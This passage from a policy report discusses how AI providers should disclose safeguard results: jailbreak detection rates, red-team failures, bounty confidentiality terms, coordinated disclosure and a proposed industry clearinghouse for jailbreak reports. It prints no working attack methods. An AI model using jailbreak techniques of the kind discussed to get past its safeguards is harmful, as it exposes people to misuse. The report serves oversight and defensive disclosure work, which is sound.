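The audit also tests compliance more than safety. The auditor has to determine whether the developer substantially followed the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor could check whether a company had measured its detection rate every quarter if the company had promised to do so in its framework. Without that promise, the company could pass the audit without ever measuring the rate.

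### Can a provider legally exaggerate?

Each of the three laws bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

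In the earlier example, a provider claimed that its safeguards caught 90% of attempts when it knew the true figure was 60%. If the claim concerned biological weapons, the provider would probably violate these laws, however many attacks the false claim prevented. If it concerned credit card fraud, these laws probably wouldn't apply, though more general laws on misleading statements might. Selective reporting is a harder case because a provider that published only its best test results might state nothing false. A court would have to decide whether the selection was materially misleading.

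The ban could also make companies say less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A large developer must still publish summaries with each new model, but it could keep these short and omit details it now volunteers. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger, because a company that publishes an honest estimate with a margin of error should have a reasonable defence if it later discovers that the true rate was worse.

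### Europe's code and its rule for social media

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

Under the EU's code of practice, regulators get more information than the public does. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, a company sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the public part as a high-level summary, which companies publish when necessary to reduce risks. Models at least as safe as comparable ones are exempt. A company can therefore meet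 its duty to publish without giving a detection rate. If it has measured one, the AI Office is more likely than the public to see it.

Bowen and colleagues welcomed a measure in the code's second draft under which Model Reports would compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, but warned that later drafts might not keep it. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require such a comparison. Even this comparison would measure how much the safeguards reduced risk in tests, not how much real misuse they caught.

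European law on social media comes closer to requiring companies to publish error rates. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies that moderate content automatically to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. According to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, companies have had to report at least once a year since February 2024.

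"Accuracy" can mean several things. If a platform's software removes 1,000 posts and 50 of the removals are mistakes, the platform can report an error rate of 5%, no matter how many harmful posts the software missed.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy criticises the Digital Services Act because counts of removals and appeals don't show whether a system works. The reports still omit precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the detection rate). Davy doubts the standard reports will ever include these figures, but thinks they could emerge from closer scrutiny of the largest platforms.

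The EU has since introduced a common template. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. They still can't tell from those volumes which platform misses the most. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the quality of the new data from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, and its title suggests that the template was not enough to make the data orderly. A law that only demanded an "accuracy rate" for AI safeguards would probably have the same weakness. To avoid it, the law would have to require companies to report the share of misuse they catch and specify how they should look for the rest.

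### Letting an outsider in

Regulators and customers can't rely on a detection rate until someone has checked it, but the evidence behind it includes private conversations and working attack methods. One solution is an embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside the company with access to its staff, systems and records. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is about such arrangements.

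With enough access, an evaluator could check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust. She could choose the random sample of unflagged conversations herself, plant test requests without warning the monitoring team, and compare the red team's full list of failures with the published one. She could also test the model with its safeguards off. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, outside evaluators had mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them little access to versions without them.

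The public would benefit only if the evaluator could publish a conclusion. A short statement would be enough. For example, the evaluator could say that the company's 85% detection rate for biological misuse is based on a fair sample, and that no critical failure has gone unfixed for more than 30 days. Customers would learn a lot from this, but attackers could use almost none of it.

An evaluator's independence is harder to protect than secrecy. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for a year may start to share their assumptions, and a company that can end the arrangement at any time can get rid of a critic. The Illinois rules for auditors would help, because they forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbid the developer from making payment depend on the result. An evaluator would also need a contract that the company couldn't cancel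 because of a bad finding.

Providers can also share results with each other. AI Frontiers reports that the Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sharing is useful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each company can fix its own without the public learning the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the channel, so that outsiders can tell whether they share reports regularly or hardly at all.

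### Embargoes and bounty agreements

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak may want to publish it, both to get credit and to press the company to fix it. Computer security specialists developed coordinated disclosure for this situation. The researcher reports the flaw privately and delays publication, usually for a few months, while the company fixes it. During that time the researcher can still warn others affected by the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has arranged such disclosures since 1988.

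The end date gives the company a reason to hurry. But the threat to publish is less believable when a jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical weapons, since a responsible researcher wouldn't publish the jailbreak even if the company did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but letting the researcher describe the finding in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. That would embarrass a slow company without revealing the method.

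OpenAI and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks have no such end date. OpenAI's terms, as AI Frontiers quotes them, cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither company's terms make clear whether a researcher may warn another company. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models and reports it to one could leave the other two exposed by obeying the agreement.

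Researchers who refuse to sign have few alternatives. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Google argues that problems with a model's answers need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or to learn whether anybody had acted on a report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some techniques let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, though the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

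It is unclear how many researchers the confidentiality terms drive away. AI Frontiers cites mostly critical comments on Hacker News about OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. One person wrote that the work was within their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask". Some commenters may never have intended to take part. The effect on public knowledge is more certain. Outsiders can't learn how many serious jailbreaks a bounty received or how long they stayed open unless the company publishes this.

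### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make several changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should allow researchers to notify governments and other affected companies. Companies should publish their rules for grading a jailbreak's severity, and accept reports on both weapons and hacking all year, instead of opening a bounty on one narrow subject for a month or two.

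In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A researcher proves their identity, accepts limited confidentiality terms and submits the jailbreak.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo.
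4. The companies make repairs and can share examples for training their classifiers.
5. When the embargo ends, the researcher receives a bounty and may publish the work with credit.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. These would be the proposal's most useful public statistics, since no company could improve them by grading its own failures leniently. They would still depend on how many researchers had looked, so a popular model might have the longest list because more people attacked it.

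In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Researchers can use it to report a flaw without going to the company first, but nobody can force the company to respond.

A thief who broke into a central collection of working jailbreaks could get methods for many models at once, so the clearinghouse would need better security than most nonprofits have. It might be safer to delete the full prompts once the flaws are fixed. Companies would pay for the bounties, so the funding rules would have to stop them from withdrawing money after a grade they dislike.

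Telling governments at the same time as companies may be the most disputed part of the proposal. Anthropic lost the ability to offer Fable 5 within days of a jailbreak report that it considered minor. Other providers may fear the same if officials receive reports before anyone has graded them. The notice could include a severity grade that neither the company nor a competitor had chosen. That should make an overreaction less likely, although it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to act anyway.

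### Why providers want confidentiality

Providers have good reasons to keep some results confidential. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak that leaks before the provider fixes it could help someone cause serious harm. The records behind a detection rate contain users' conversations, most of which are innocent, and exact classifier settings are valuable to competitors as well as attackers.

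Anthropic's secrecy about its threat priorities fits this pattern. The company has also argued for legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, because researchers without them may sell jailbreaks on the black market. A bounty can serve that purpose whether or not it requires researchers to stay silent permanently about what they found.

These reasons mostly justify hiding methods, raw records and unfixed failures. They are much weaker reasons for hiding totals, repair times and general accounts of failures the provider has fixed.

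### A table of tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, auditors and governments different levels of detail about the same result. The table applies it to the main safeguard results, using judgement because nobody has tested how attackers would respond to each item.

| Result | Who should see it, and when | Arguments for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, with its margin of error | Public: overall and for broad types of harm, at release and every six months. Auditors and governments: rates by language, product and technique, as soon as they exist | Customers can compare providers and press weak ones to improve. Broad rates give attackers little help, but a rate for each language could tell them which to use |
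| Red-team hours | Public: at release, with the testers' skills, budget and access. Auditors: full transcripts | Readers can't interpret a list of failures without knowing how hard anyone looked. A long, unsuccessful attack may also discourage people |
| Number and severity of failures | Governments and affected providers: serious failures within days. Customers: before a repair if they can take precautions. Public: totals at each severity level, after repair or when the embargo ends | News of an unfixed failure encourages attackers to search for it. The end date stops a provider from hiding it forever |
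| Time to fix | Public: the typical and longest times, every six months. Auditors: every open case | Puts pressure on slow providers without revealing a weakness |
| False positives | Public: at release, at the same settings as the detection rate | Shows whether a provider improved detection by blocking legitimate users |
| Attack method | Provider: immediately. Other affected providers: during the embargo. Vetted researchers: after repair. Public: a general description after repair, but no working prompts for weapons | People with no skill could reuse a published method, while only the providers can repair the safeguards on their own systems |

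Experts would dispute several rows. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell an organisation about its own faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep such agreements but narrow them. Narrow agreements seem better suited to biological weapons, where a published prompt could remain dangerous on models that nobody can repair. Moussouris's objection is stronger when a jailbreak has been fixed and exposed only minor software flaws.

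There is also disagreement about whether to publish detection rates for each type of harm. The British advice to stadiums and stations would weigh against publishing them, although it fits chatbots less well. Davy's argument about social media supports publishing them, because a regulator can't judge whether a system works without knowing what it misses.

Those who publish results must also decide whether to name the provider. Britain's AI Security Institute once published anonymised results for four leading models, and the GAO later published anonymised results too. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, and it prevents attackers from going straight to the weakest model. But it also keeps customers from avoiding that model and frees the company responsible from pressure to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish figures for each model by name.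 FAR.AI already ranks models publicly, so anonymity in official reports may now protect companies more than it hinders attackers.

How much governments should see is also in dispute. Bowen and colleagues would make companies give approved government bodies the details they withhold from the public. Illinois lets a developer redact the audit report before the state reads it. Redaction limits leaks and protects trade secrets, but if the redacted part describes an unfixed route to a biological weapon, the officials who would have to respond to an attack may not know about it.
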